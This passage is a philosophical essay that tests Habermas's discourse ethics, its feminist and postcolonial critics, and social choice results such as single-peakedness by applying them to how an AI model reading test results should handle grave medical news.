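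Bargaining can also hide an interest that the parties share. In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), Habermas calls such interests "suppressed generalizable interests". Existing institutions hide them. To look for them, a critic compares the norms in force with those that people would have adopted through discourse. This comparison is necessarily conjectural because the discussion never took place.

Habermas considers a compromise fair if the interests in dispute cannot be generalised, meaning shared by everyone, and the parties have roughly equal power. Otherwise, the compromise may conceal a shared interest or mostly reflect the stronger side's power. People who disagree about whether an assistant should open with a summary can fairly compromise. Compromise is less suitable for questions about grave news, because patients may have a shared interest that nobody has yet identified and a sick person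 has far less power than a hospital.

### What Kant's test leaves to imagination

Habermas developed (U) to replace Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells each person to act only on a maxim, or personal rule, that they could will as a universal law. One person can apply this test alone, as they can contractualist tests that look for principles nobody could reasonably reject. In a passage that Habermas quotes, the philosopher Thomas McCarthy instead has me submit my maxim to everyone else, so that we can test together whether it holds universally.

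Under Kant's test, a software engineer who would want to know her own prognosis can will that everyone should learn theirs. A son who would want his family to protect him from hearing his can just as consistently will the opposite. The "contradictory" older adults in the Shanghai study might even reach both results, one as the patient and the other as the relative.

A careful Kantian would imagine both positions before deciding. Habermas objects that this works only among people whose lives are much alike. He argues that Kant could assume anyone can imagine themselves in anyone else's situation because Kant overlooked the traditions in which people form their identities. If the engineer and the son come from different traditions, she is likely to imagine him as a version of herself who is nervous about doctors, so she needs him to correct her.

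### Testing Tell, Family and Ask

An invented meeting about the assistant that reads test results can illustrate how such corrections might work. It includes a mother of young children who would want to know if she were dying, a widower who would not, a daughter caring for her own mother, a grandfather who believes such matters belong to the family, and an oncologist. The example cannot show which rule is right, because Habermas leaves that decision to the people actually concerned.

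They first suppose that every assistant follows each rule with every patient, and work out how that would affect each of them. "Tell" would give the mother time to plan but burden the widower with knowledge he doesn't want. "Family" would spare him that knowledge but leave her uninformed. "Family" also has a flaw that appears only when everyone follows it. If assistants tell healthy patients that their scans are clear and tell the others to speak to their families, that advice will reveal the bad news. If assistants tell everyone that the scan is clear, hearing this will soon reassure nobody. "Ask" would suit both the mother and the widower better, though the question itself may frighten them.

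Next they give their reasons. The mother says people have a right to the truth. The grandfather asks where this right comes from, and she can't answer him by repeating the claim. She explains that she wants to choose a guardian for her children while she still can. He can see why this matters without sharing her general view of truth-telling.

The daughter says that her family does not talk about death. This explains her behaviour, but it gives the others no reason to adopt her rule. She then says that the news would destroy her mother's hope, the fear that caregivers expressed in the Indian survey. The widower says this describes him exactly, while the mother of young children says she would rather plan than hope. The daughter's reason therefore supports withholding the news from people like the widower, but not from everyone, and her own mother has not yet said which she would prefer.

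The daughter also has an interest of her own, because she will do the nursing and needs to know what is coming. The others can accept this as a reason for the assistant to help patients involve their relatives early, but it does not show that relatives should know while the patient doesn't. The oncologist adds that patients often misread survival figures, which affects how the assistant should explain them.

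Both "Tell" and "Family" now face objections that everyone can understand from the objector's position. The reasons that have survived support a more general norm, that nobody should force grave news on patients or withhold it from them against their wishes. "Ask" is one way of following it. The participants can also improve "Ask". The question alarms people because it arrives with a bad result, so the assistant could put it to every user before they have had a test. This option was not among the original three rules, so a vote on them could not have produced it.

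The grandfather still objects. He doesn't want to choose, even in advance, because he thinks a good son knows what to do without instructions. The others can offer to let him give one standing answer, "speak to my son", and point out that an assistant that never asks will guess wrongly for many people. He might accept the question as a small burden because it protects the mother and the widower. Or he might reply that the general norm rests on the assumption that a patient has wishes separate from the family's, which he disputes.

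The two versions of (U) could give different results here. Suppose the grandfather could accept the new "Ask" but would still prefer "Family". "Ask" could pass the 1996 version but, on a natural reading, would fail the 1983 version, which requires everyone to be able to prefer a norm's effects to those of the alternatives. The later version accepts more norms, but its results depend heavily on what "could" means. If the grandfather gives in because he is tired or outnumbered, his agreement is not the kind (U) requires. He and the mother can still disagree about whether it is better to die knowing, which remains an ethical question.

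### Can anyone prove (U)?

The grandfather may also ask why he should accept (U) itself. In 1983, Habermas hoped to derive it from the rules of argument and a weak idea of what it means to justify a norm. He later sketched the reasoning as follows. If a discussion excludes nobody and gives everyone equal rights to speak, only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests and values can influence its outcome. If it is also free of deception and coercion, only reasons can decide the outcome. A norm that gains acceptance in this way is therefore one that all concerned could jointly accept.

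The weak point is the step from an equal right to speak to equal weight for everyone's interests. A council of nobles might invite the peasants to speak, listen to them, and still argue, sincerely and without threats, that noble interests matter more. The peasants would probably refuse to agree, but that would only leave the council without a consensus. The nobles would have broken no rule about who may speak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of Habermas's critics or followers, except possibly William Rehg, thinks the derivation works.

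Other critics say that the argument is circular because the rules of discussion already contain the equality it is supposed to establish. Habermas replies that these rules impose duties within argument, not moral duties. Letting everyone into a discussion, for instance, does not commit anyone to norms that bind everyone outside it. This is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but the less moral content the rules have, the less clear it is how a moral principle could follow from them.

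Apel concedes that any attempt to derive a first principle from something else ends in an infinite regress, a circle or a dogma. But he argues that a principle can be justified in another way if nobody can dispute it without relying on it. Even if he is right, his argument directly covers only what people owe one another while they argue. A doctor could treat a patient as an equal in a seminar on medical ethics and deny that this settles anything about how to treat the patient on the ward. Apel tries to answer this objection, but a performative contradiction within an argument does not by itself establish what people owe one another outside it.

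In his considered view, Habermas treats (U) as a proposal he reached by abduction, meaning he inferred it as the best explanation of how people can still justify moral norms after losing a common tradition. People can test (U) by checking whether the norms it selects command universal agreement, and Habermas suggests human rights as an example.

Judging (U) by its results is the best reply to the failed derivation, but people who do so rely on their existing moral convictions, which were shaped by history. Habermas acknowledges that ethnocentric assumptions may have slipped into (U), as anti-colonial critics say they have, and he wanted the derivation to remove that suspicion. Without the derivation, a developer can still offer (U) to the grandfather and defend it, but can't tell him that he contradicts himself by refusing it.

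The philosopher Seyla Benhabib would drop (U), which she considers redundant, and keep (D), supported by two openly moral premises, universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity. Because these premises are explicit, anyone who disagrees can see which commitments to challenge. Habermas moved some way towards her position as he added stronger premises to his own justification.

The best reason to keep (U) is that it gives participants something specific to examine, namely how a general practice would affect each person. This is how the meeting discovered that "Family" would undermine good news as well as bad. (D) requires that participants be able to agree, but it doesn't specify how they should reach agreement. (U) can guide them even if nobody can prove it, so Benhabib's premises and Habermas's principle can be used together.

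### Does it make sense to judge jointly?

Christopher McMahon's objection concerns the word "jointly". It could mean, in a weak sense, that people judge independently whether a norm serves everyone and happen to agree, or, in a strong sense, that the group makes a single collective judgement. McMahon thinks Habermas intends the strong sense and argues that it is incoherent, because if each person must suspend judgement until everyone else has voted, nobody has a reason to judge from their own position. He adds that nobody could break a valid norm, because an agreement that needs everyone would end as soon as one person departed from it, leaving no norm by which to criticise that person.

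Habermas can answer by dropping the requirement that anyone suspend judgement. The mother can come to the meeting convinced that "Tell" is right, hear the widower, and change her mind. She judges from her own position throughout, but her final judgement depends on objections she would not have thought of alone. The agreement is joint because each person's acceptance has withstood the others' reasons.

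As for breaking norms, Habermas distinguishes knowing what is right from doing it, since moral insight motivates people only weakly. A relative who agrees to "Ask" and then hides a letter from the hospital may have given in to fear. The others can still criticise her for breaking the norm unless she has a new reason against it. This reply saves joint judgement by making it less collective than some of Habermas's language suggests, and closer to a set of individual judgements reached through the same argument.

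### The line between moral and ethical questions

Benhabib, McCarthy, Hilary Putnam and Matthias Kettner all deny that Habermas can sharply separate moral questions from ethical ones. They argue mainly that the values he assigns to ethics also enter his account of a valid norm. Participants can't decide whether "Tell" harms the widower without some view of what counts as harm, and that view depends partly on what they think makes a life or a death go well. Habermas concedes that a "remnant of the good" lies at the core of the right. Kettner adds that Habermas establishes the distinction by how he defines his terms. Feminist critics object to what the distinction leaves out of morality.

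Rainer Forst is one of the few who defend the distinction. He draws it by the kind of justification each claim needs, which can differ even when two claims draw on the same values. If the grandfather says that a good death is one the family manages, he needs reasons that make sense of his own life and the lives of those who share it with him. If he says that every assistant should withhold bad news, he is claiming authority over strangers and owes them reasons they could not fairly reject from their own point of view.

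Forst's defence of the distinction between moral and ethical questions is better than one that sorts topics or values into categories, and it fits the fact that people can discuss any norm in either way. The distinction is still hard to apply. Forst's version identifies who has to justify what to whom, but the participants still have to argue about whether a justification succeeds. For example, people who disagree about whether ignorance harms a dying patient may also disagree about which reasons she could fairly reject.

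### Speaking for people who are absent

No meeting could include everyone a norm affects, partly because some of them are not yet born. Habermas therefore lets participants argue on behalf of others by imagining their points of view, which he calls advocatory discourse. In the extreme case, two people could represent everyone else. Critics reply that two people are hardly better than one at imagining the views of all humanity. If they are right, Habermas loses most of his advantage over Kant.

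The advantage does shrink, but how much depends on whether anyone can check what the advocates say. The gap between patients' and family caregivers' answers in the Indian hospital survey suggests how far a discussion among relatives could stray from patients' wishes if they spoke for patients without asking them, though it doesn't show how well caregivers predict those wishes. A single patient in the discussion could challenge the relatives, and other patients could challenge her if she overgeneralised from her own case. Future generations can't correct their advocates in this way. Those advocates can still expose one another's prejudices in a real discussion, but they can't learn from it what the absent people would have said.

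## How can deliberation present one group's view as universal?

People who deliberate can correct one another's prejudices only where those prejudices differ. Suppose a developer asks twelve people to choose a rule for the assistant that reads test results. They are oncologists, software engineers and volunteers for a patients' rights charity, and all grew up in families that talked openly about illness. Each imagines being the patient and concludes, "I would want to know." They discuss the distress that "Tell" would cause and agree that it is worth bearing, because patients need time to prepare. When the chair asks for objections, nobody has one, so the panel reports that everyone affected could accept "Tell".

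All twelve were sincere, nobody pressured anyone, and each had the same chance to speak. They broke only the rule against exclusion, and they may not have noticed, because nobody else had asked to join. Inviting the widower who doesn't want to know and the grandfather who thinks such matters belong to the family would help. But several critics of discourse ethics and deliberative democracy argue that a group can invite such people and still mistake one outlook for everyone's.

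### One kind of person stands for everyone

Benhabib calls the panel's kind of reasoning "substitutionalist" because one kind of person stands in for everyone. *Interactive Universalism, the Concrete Other, and Discourse Ethics* (Abbott, 2023) sets out her argument. In Enlightenment tests such as Kant's, the "anyone" who must be able to accept a rule is a pure reasoner without a body, relatives or a past. Benhabib thinks philosophers modelled this figure on the male head of a household. They then treated justice as the centre of morality and the care of children or ageing parents as a private matter. She finds a similar fault in John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be.

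Benhabib's remedy is to consider each person from two standpoints. A patient is a "generalized other", with the same moral rights as anyone else, and also a "concrete other", with a particular life history, needs and limitations. The panel considered a patient's right to information but overlooked a widower who had watched his wife spend her last months counting the days. She calls her position "interactive universalism". It starts from such differences without approving all of them, and it still requires fairness, reciprocity and some test of whether a norm can hold for everyone. Benhabib (2004), in *Reclaiming Universalism*, adds that we owe a justification to everyone whose interests our actions affect, or to someone who represents them.

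She criticizes how philosophers have carried out the universalist ideal, but she thinks the ideal can survive this criticism. She relies on participants to correct their mistakes through further dialogue. If the engineers describe the widower as "in denial", he can tell them that he nursed his wife through the same illness and knows what he is declining to hear. They can't settle their disagreement about the assistant without clearing up this misunderstanding, so trying to agree gives them a reason to clear it up.

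The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young doubted that people can swap perspectives in the way deliberation seems to require. According to La Caze's *Seeing Oneself through the Eyes of the Other* (2020), Young held that we cannot understand other people's experiences by imagining ourselves in their place, because life histories and social positions vary too much. In her view, we owe one another respect, but our positions remain asymmetrical. An engineer who imagines being a widower may become confident that she understands him and stop asking him questions.

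This objection is stronger against imagined dialogue than against real dialogue. Both philosophers want the engineers to ask the widower, and they differ mainly over what the engineers can claim to understand afterwards. To test "Tell", the engineers need to know that he rejects the rule, what reason he gives, and whether anyone has answered it, but they don't need to share his experience. Young's argument does undermine the panel's report, since twelve people can't find out by introspection what everyone could accept. La Caze, who criticises parts of Young's account, argues that self-respect complicates that account. For instance, if the mother who wants to choose a guardian for her children defers to the widower, the group may overlook her reason.

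Dialogue can correct a mistaken description of someone only if the person described can contest it and the others take the correction seriously. Young and the American philosopher Nancy Fraser both think ordinary deliberation often fails to meet this condition.

### Whose interest counts as common?

Many supporters of deliberation ask participants to set aside their particular loyalties and look for a common good. Young argues in *Social Difference as a Political Resource* that this tends to favour dominant groups. She assumes that societies place people in unequal positions, where they learn different things about how rules work. People in the stronger positions also have more influence over how a public defines its problems, so their own concerns look general, while poor people's claims to higher wages or more social support look like "special interests". On the panel, "the good of patients"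 might come to mean well-informed choices. A daughter who says she will have to give up her job to nurse her mother would then seem to be talking only about herself.

Other theorists think group claims are the greater danger. Young discusses Jean Elshtain, who argues that such claims turn politics into a contest of self-interested demands and make dialogue impossible. David Miller worries that group claims can weaken the national identity that trust between citizens depends on. Todd Gitlin and David Harvey say the claims divide people who share an interest in opposing corporate power.

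Young answers that these movements' most important claims are appeals to justice, which they think the wider public ought to accept. The movements also tell the public things it did not know. The daughter's remark fits this description because she reports a consequence of the rule that the others had missed.

Young's criticism applies to seeking agreement by setting differences aside. It doesn't count against (U), because (U) requires participants to consider how a norm affects each person, and they can't do that unless people describe their circumstances. Elshtain's worry does apply to claims based only on group membership. If the daughter said only "As a carer, I support 'Family'", the mother would have nothing to assess.

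Expectations about how people should speak can also favour one group. Scudder (2015) reports that Young and the political theorist Lynn Sanders both think a rule permitting only rational argument favours those in power, including white men, and excludes people who communicate through emotional speech or rhetoric. Suppose the daughter says, "If that machine tells her, she'll turn her face to the wall," and the note-taker writes "concern about emotional impact". The daughter was predicting that her mother would refuse food and treatment, which the panel could have checked, but the record describes only a feeling. Habermas expects speakers to turn personal fears into reasons for everyone, and in the process somebody else's summary can replace what they meant.

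Habermas can reply that participants may also discuss what counts as a good reason, so the daughter is entitled to challenge both the summary and the standard behind it. This is a good defence of the ideal, but in a real meeting she would probably have to make her challenge in the style of speech whose authority she disputes.

### Leaving job titles at the door

Fraser (1990), in *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, argues that people cannot remove differences of status by agreeing to ignore them. She was responding to Habermas's early work on the "public sphere", the arena in which citizens discuss their common affairs. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, participants were supposed to set aside birth and fortune and speak as if they were equals. Her argument would also apply to a developer who asked the panellists to forget who is a consultant and who is a cleaner.

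Fraser draws on historians who found that this arena depended on excluding people. Geoff Eley describes the clubs and societies where middle-class men learned to speak in public. These were far from open to everyone, and their members' manners set them apart from both aristocrats and common people. The men came to see themselves as a "universal class" fit to govern the rest. Joan Landes argues that French republicans promoted an austere style of speech they considered rational and manly, in opposition to salons where women had more influence. In both cases, talk of openness and reason helped establish a new elite.

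Fraser argues that unequal groups in a society develop styles of speech that other people value unequally, and that participants who pretend no inequality exists cannot correct for its effects. She cites research showing that men interrupt women more often than the reverse and take longer turns. She also quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge's observation that subordinate groups are "heard to say 'yes' when what they have said is 'no.'" Deliberation can then present the dominant group's view as everyone's. For example, if a cleaner on a panel says, "Well, you'd know best, doctor," the chair may count her as agreeing, and the report may record a unanimous decision.

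Fraser still considers some form of the public sphere indispensable. She proposes that participants discuss their inequalities openly instead of ignoring them, which she thinks fits the spirit of Habermas's later ethics. Discourse ethicists can agree, since Habermas's fourth presupposition rules out internal pressure, and a cleaner who feels unable to contradict a doctor is under that kind of pressure.

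But Fraser also doubts that people can deliberate as peers at all in a society with systematic domination, and holds that equal participation requires rough social equality. If she is right, no panel that a developer could convene today would fully meet that standard. How far unequal status distorts well-run meetings is an empirical question that deliberative theorists now consider part of their field. According to *Feminism, Capitalism, and Critique* (2017), several ideas in Fraser's essay have become established in that field, including attention to inequality within deliberation and the view that participants may argue from self-interest, provided that fairness and rights constrain it.

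### Does every consensus exclude someone?

In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe calls the ideal of free deliberation by all on matters of common concern a "conceptual impossibility". Her first premise comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. People can use a word or follow a rule together only if they already agree in many judgements about how to apply it, and that agreement comes from a shared way of living. Mouffe infers that every procedure carries ethical commitments, and that the particular ways of life that seem to obstruct free discussion also make discussion possible.

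For example, if every panel member regards dying in ignorance as a harm and dread as a passing discomfort, they have settled much of the question before they start deliberating.

Her second premise is that any agreement rules out some courses of action and the interests they would have served. In *Agonistics*, Mouffe (2013) concludes that people must give up the search for a consensus without exclusion. She would still put some limits on political conflict, but she wants people to acknowledge those limits as political decisions and stop presenting them as requirements of morality or reason.

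Knops (2012), in *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation*, accuses Mouffe of a performative contradiction, the fault that Apel found in anyone who argues against the conditions of argument. Mouffe claims that universal rational agreement is impossible, but she offers everyone reasons to accept this claim. Gürsözlü defends her by saying that she presents her own view as one more "hegemony", a particular outlook that holds the position of a universal one. Knops replies that she still makes a universal assertion and supports it with reasons. However, someone can offer reasons to everyone without believing that everyone could be brought to agree, which weakens his charge.

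A better reply is that "exclusion" can mean two things. The first is ruling out alternatives, which every decision does. An assistant can't both reveal a prognosis to a patient and withhold it, but choosing one rule over the other doesn't make the choice falsely universal. The second, more serious kind occurs when a group discards somebody's reason without answering it, or can't understand the reason because the group lacks the concepts to do so. Mouffe shows that this can happen in any discussion, but not that it always does. People can also come to share more than they did at the start. The grandfather and the mother had different ideas about honesty, but he still came to see why she wanted time to choose a guardian.

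Knops keeps the useful part of Mouffe's argument by treating conflict as a stage of deliberation, in which people identify how an agreement is partial so they can reach a less partial one. On this view, the panel would name the people who had examined the "Tell" rule and the objections they had considered, instead of writing that everyone could accept it.

### A European story of progress

Habermas answers the suspicion that (U) is Eurocentric by starting with (D). He assumes that people in every society argue, at least informally, and that no other practice could replace argument as a way of solving problems, so he thinks (D)'s neutrality would be difficult to dispute. He is less confident about (U). He hoped that his derivation of (U), which is disputed, would clear it of suspicion, but he says the derivation also needs support from modernization theory, which describes how societies move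 from a shared traditional order to one in which people must justify their norms. He also admits that the structure of communication cannot by itself show that a community ought to leave its own values behind for an egalitarian universalism.

(U) therefore depends partly on an account of history, and the American philosopher Amy Allen objects to accounts of this kind. In a passage that Abbott quotes, she argues that Benhabib takes as her standard "the principal achievement of European modernity", which Abbott identifies as a secular and self-critical attitude to inherited norms. He adds that Benhabib's approach ranks "conventional" moral systems, in which people mostly follow such norms, below "postconventional" ones. If Allen's argument is right, a participant who reasons from tradition seems to be at an earlier stage of development, when in fact he disagrees. The panel might listen politely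 to the grandfather and then discount his view as one that people outgrow. Allen's remark is about Benhabib, but it also applies to (U) if (U) needs modernization theory.

Enrique Dussel, an Argentine-born philosopher who worked in Mexico and debated with Apel, argued that modernity began with the conquest of the Americas in 1492 and that the conquered peoples suffered for it. He rejected the story that Europe achieved modernity alone and then offered it to others. He also objected that discourse ethics sets out how members of a community of argument should treat one another, while the worst injustice is done to people whom the community does not recognise as members. Those people first have to make themselves heard from outside, and the rules of discussion do not cover how they can do that.

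Both criticisms concern how the ideal is justified more than how meetings are run. One reply is that a principle's origin doesn't settle whether it is valid, so defenders can drop the story of progress if the case for (U) holds without it. Habermas offers such a case when he starts from people who share no tradition but want to settle their conflicts peacefully. This describes the grandfather and the engineers, whose families now use the same assistant, and it doesn't require anyone to rank their cultures.

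Defenders can also point out that Dussel's complaint appeals to something like equal respect, since he objects that some people suffered for an order in which they had no say. Benhabib's *In Defense of Universalism* (1994) observes that the minimal content of universal respect has become less controversial than the claim that reason can justify it. She thinks even critics such as the philosopher Richard Rorty would accept some version of the principle.

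These replies support a more modest version of (U). Defenders can recommend it to people who want to resolve a conflict by argument, but they can't treat a refusal as a sign of backwardness. They also have to accept that a community might prefer to keep its own practice and stay out of the discussion.

### Why "Ask" may be partial too

The earlier meeting favoured "Ask" because it gave the mother the news and spared the widower. A defender of "Family" can object that "Ask" turns a disagreement about who should decide into a question for one person to answer. The mother can live entirely by her own values under this rule, but the grandfather can't. He can tell the assistant to give the news to his son, as it would under "Family". This gives him the outcome he wants, but only after he has made a choice that he thinks a sick man should never have to make. "Ask" treats him as an individual who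 has delegated a decision to his relatives, although he sees himself as a member of a family to which the decision already belonged.

Gaon (1998), in *Pluralizing Universal "Man"*, argues that Habermas can separate moral questions from questions about the good life only by assuming a participant who can step back from the relationships and loyalties that make up their identity. Without any such assumption, she argues, his theory has too little content to guide anyone, but adding enough to guide people brings in a particular idea of the person. Her objection is to the ideal itself, so better chairing would not resolve it.

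Defenders of "Ask" might reply that it imposes the smallest burden. The grandfather has to answer one question, while "Family" could deprive the mother of the last months in which she can plan. This comparison is plausible, but it depends on considering a lost choice worse than an unwanted one, and people who prize individual choice are the most likely to think so.

A better argument for them is Young's point that members of a social group often disagree about their interests. The grandfather speaks for his family, but his wife may want to hear the news. As the Indian hospital survey suggests, an assistant that consults only relatives will sometimes withhold news from people who want it. This reason for asking her doesn't depend on valuing choice for its own sake, and the grandfather, who cares about his wife, can see its force. He may still reply that she would be better off not being asked,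 whatever her answer, and then the two sides really do disagree about what is good for her.

As a compromise, the developer could have the assistant ask each household during setup how the family handles medical news, and let them answer together. That would suit the grandfather, but it would also let a confident daughter answer for a mother who says nothing.

### Is the regress vicious?

Each fix has added a new assumption. The panel that chose "Tell" assumed that everyone wants information. Choosing "Ask" means assuming that patients should have their own say, and asking the household means assuming that its members can speak freely in front of one another.

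Suppose a norm were valid only if the people who chose it could first show that they had not chosen it from any particular outlook. They would need a neutral procedure to show this, then a neutral way to choose that procedure, and so on without end, so no norm could be valid.

Habermas sets a weaker requirement for justification. On his analogy between moral rightness and truth, people who claim that a norm is valid accept an obligation to defend it against all future objections. A group can therefore be justified in adopting a norm once it has answered the objections it knows about, without first completing an infinite series. Each new objection, like the grandfather's, gives the group a specific fault to examine, and the rule may improve as a result. On this view, the regress shows only that an agreement must stay open to challenge. Supporters of "Ask" could describe it as the best-supported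 default so far, with one serious objection outstanding, but not as neutral.

This answer depends on people being able to object and get a fair hearing. If everyone who judges the grandfather's complaint already thinks that a patient's wishes are separate from the family's, they will keep concluding that he has misunderstood. An agreement can then stay open to objections for years without anyone examining the assumption he disputes.

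In the meantime, the assistant has to decide how to handle tonight's scan. A developer who knows that a rule may favour one group has some reason to prefer errors that people can still correct. The assistant can withhold a result today and reveal it tomorrow, but it can't take back a prognosis the patient has read. This favours "Ask" over "Tell" as a provisional rule, but not a long delay, because the mother can't recover the months in which she might have chosen a guardian.

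### What the critics' remedies could detect

*Elements of communicative democracy*, a page of the wiki Internet: Knowledge and Community, quotes Young's proposal to add greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to critical argument, because they help people speak across differences when they share little understanding. Greeting acknowledges the other people present before anyone argues with them. A story can reveal a harm that nobody knew to ask about. For example, a panel might discuss whether patients should learn the truth but not consider where they would be when they learned it, until a son describes how his father read a report alone in a hospital car park and then drove home. But a story can't show how often such things happen or whether they justify a general rule, and a panel may give too much weight to whoever tells one well.

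Young also wants discussions to include people from different social positions, so the group can learn from each of them how a rule works. For the assistant, these people would include patients, relatives who provide care, nurses who answer questions at night, and interpreters whom families ask to soften a diagnosis. Such a panel would probably have noticed that "Tell" leaves nurses to deal with the consequences. It would still miss disagreement among people who share a position. One Korean American member couldn't have represented the Korean Americans in the Los Angeles survey, who were almost evenly divided over whether to tell a patient the diagnosis. Young warns that trying to define what a group has in common can silence some of its members.

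Fraser proposes that disadvantaged groups also meet separately, in what she calls "subaltern counterpublics". Her main example is the American feminist movement, with its own journals, bookshops and conferences. Women in the movement developed terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape", which made it easier to raise those wrongs with a wider public. Similarly, patients who met without doctors or relatives might find that several of them had pretended not to know their diagnosis to protect their children. They would be unlikely to say this on a mixed panel. However, Fraser acknowledges that some counterpublics are anti-democratic and that even egalitarian ones may exclude people. A separate meeting also can't show that outsiders could accept its conclusions, so its members eventually have to bring them to a broader discussion.

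Publishing dissent would be one way to meet Mouffe's demand that people acknowledge that the limits they set are political. The panel would list each objection it had overruled, who would be affected, and why the majority was not persuaded. Readers could then see that the grandfather had rejected "Ask" and that nobody had fully answered him, so the developer could not report a consensus. But the list would include only objections that people voiced and the note-taker understood, so it would omit the cleaner who deferred to the doctor. The developer could also publish every objection without changing anything in response.

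Finally, people could have a right to reopen the decision. In Mouffe's summary of Benhabib's rules for deliberation, all participants may question the topics under discussion and the rules of the procedure, and people left out of the group may challenge its membership if they can show that the norm affects them. The public could then correct mistakes that emerge only in use, such as patients guessing their diagnosis because the assistant has asked how much they want to know. The right would be less useful to people who lack the time or health to complain, and organised groups might use it to wear down opponents. It wouldn't help a patient whose assistant had followed "Family" and kept a result from her, because she wouldn't know there was anything to challenge.

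## What changes when people deliberate before they vote?

The grandfather may still reject "Ask" on the last afternoon, and the developer will need a rule even if the panel has carefully recorded its dissent. Most practical designs therefore have people talk and then vote.

Theorists long treated talking and voting as rival ideas of democracy. In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), the political theorist Jon Elster contrasted a market, where people express private preferences and a mechanism adds them up, with a forum, where people defend their preferences in public and may change them. On the most hopeful view of the forum, voting becomes unnecessary because, as Elster put it, "a rational discussion would tend to produce unanimous preferences".

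Few groups decide purely by consensus. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, mentions the Quakers as a rare example, and finds it more realistic to expect people to deliberate first and then vote. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, want powerful AI systems to follow humanity's considered will, but they also accept that turning many people's judgements into one decision requires an aggregation rule, and they don't say which rule is right.

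Talking first could still make the vote work better. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, argue that deliberation can create conditions under which the impossibility results no longer threaten democratic decisions. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must accept any combination of rankings, so if discussion makes some combinations unlikely, a rule will probably face fewer of them. Curato and colleagues add that deliberation can lead people to agree to limit new options, which might have kept the clumsy copy of "Ask" off the ballot. Miller (1992), in *Deliberative Democracy and Social Choice*, suggests that a deliberating group might also choose a voting rule that suits the issue.

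### Three rules on one line

Most of this argument depends on a property called single-peakedness. A set of rankings is single-peaked if the options can be arranged from left to right so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite on either side. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting on such rankings never produces a cycle. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite wins.

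Suppose discussion leads everyone to see the three rules for grave news as points on a line from most to least disclosure: Tell, Ask, Family. Anyone whose favourite is Tell or Family must then rank Ask second, while anyone whose favourite is Ask may rank either of the others second. This allows four of the six possible rankings and excludes the two that put Ask last. One of those two is Family, Tell, Ask, which the third group held in the earlier example of a majority cycle.

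Without those two rankings, a cycle is impossible. Anyone who prefers Tell to Ask must now rank Tell first and Family last. So if a majority prefers Tell to Ask, the same majority prefers Tell to Family, and Tell beats both. The same reasoning applies if a majority prefers Family to Ask. If neither happens, nothing beats Ask. In the earlier example, the third group would move to Family, Ask, Tell, and Ask would then beat each of the other rules by two thirds to one third. Majority voting on single-peaked rankings also gives voters no reason to misreport their preferences, whereas the Borda count sometimes does.

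List calls the agreement behind such a line "meta-agreement", meaning that people share a view of what is at issue but still disagree about the answer. He and his colleagues illustrate this with a discussion of energy. Participants first realise that they are trading cost against the environment. They then learn that coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Finally, each person picks a favourite and ranks the other options by their distance from it. Dryzek and List expect deliberation to help people reach meta-agreement because participants have to give reasons or appeal to shared interests.

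But a shared line doesn't show that people have found a shared interest. In the earlier vote, the preferences of the 55 and the 45 already fitted one line perfectly, and Tell won although 45 people ranked it last. List points out that preferences can be both single-peaked and polarised. Single-peakedness makes the majority's verdict consistent, but the minority may have as much reason to object as before.

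### Who draws the line?

The ranking Family, Tell, Ask makes sense if the options are ordered by how much the patient has to decide. "Family" requires nothing of the patient, "Tell" gives them hard news with no choice about hearing it, and "Ask" makes them choose.

The second group, who ranked Ask, Family, Tell, don't fit this new line of Family, Tell, Ask. If discussion changed their ranking to Ask, Tell, Family, then Tell would beat each of the other rules by two thirds to one third. No one's first choice changes between the two versions, but Ask wins if the group thinks about disclosure and Tell wins if it thinks about the burden of choosing. A chair who opens the meeting with "How much should patients learn?" may have influenced the result before anyone has argued for a rule.

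Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the Elusive Notion of Meta-Agreement*, argue that meta-agreement requires far more than its supporters admit. The words people use to justify their choices carry approval or disapproval, so nobody is likely to defend "Family" as the least open option. Its defenders need their own value, such as protection, at the other end of the line. Everyone must then accept that a more open rule is always less protective. The mother of young children would deny this, because knowing her prognosis helps her protect them. Participants must also agree on the relevant facts, including whether the question in "Ask" gives the diagnosis away.

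Once the group thinks it has settled all this, someone who still ranks "Ask" last looks irrational. Ottonelli and Porello object that this person may have understood the shared words differently or never accepted the line. They add that people can support the same policy for different reasons, as various kinds of feminists and liberals have done with gender quotas. Such people agree on an answer without agreeing on what the question is about, and Ottonelli and Porello think this can respect pluralism more than meta-agreement does.

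Their objection weakens the case for a single line, but majority voting can be consistent without one. The economist Amartya Sen showed that it is consistent if every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks last, one that nobody ranks first, or one that nobody ranks in the middle. The proof above used only the fact that nobody ranked "Ask" last, and people could have many different reasons for that. List also reports that majority cycles seem to be rare even without deliberation. If so, avoiding them is a fairly small benefit, and a developer shouldn't press everyone into one group's way of seeing the problem to achieve it.

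Theory also doesn't guarantee that discussion will improve people's rankings. List proved a result about discussion that resembles Arrow's theorem. It requires that a discussion can start from any set of rankings, leaves everyone with a consistent ranking, preserves unanimity, and lets each person's starting view make some difference to their own final view. It also requires that people's final views of any two options depend only on everyone's starting views of those two. With three or more options, the only process that meets all these conditions is one in which nobody ever changes their mind.

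The last condition is the one to drop, since what the mother says about "Family" might reasonably change how someone compares "Tell" with "Ask". Without it, though, a participant might misstate their view of one option to influence opinions about others. In computer simulations reported in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021), deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions.

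### What deliberative polls have found

The best evidence on real people comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. Participants spend a weekend discussing the issues in small moderated groups and questioning experts who disagree with one another, then answer the survey again.

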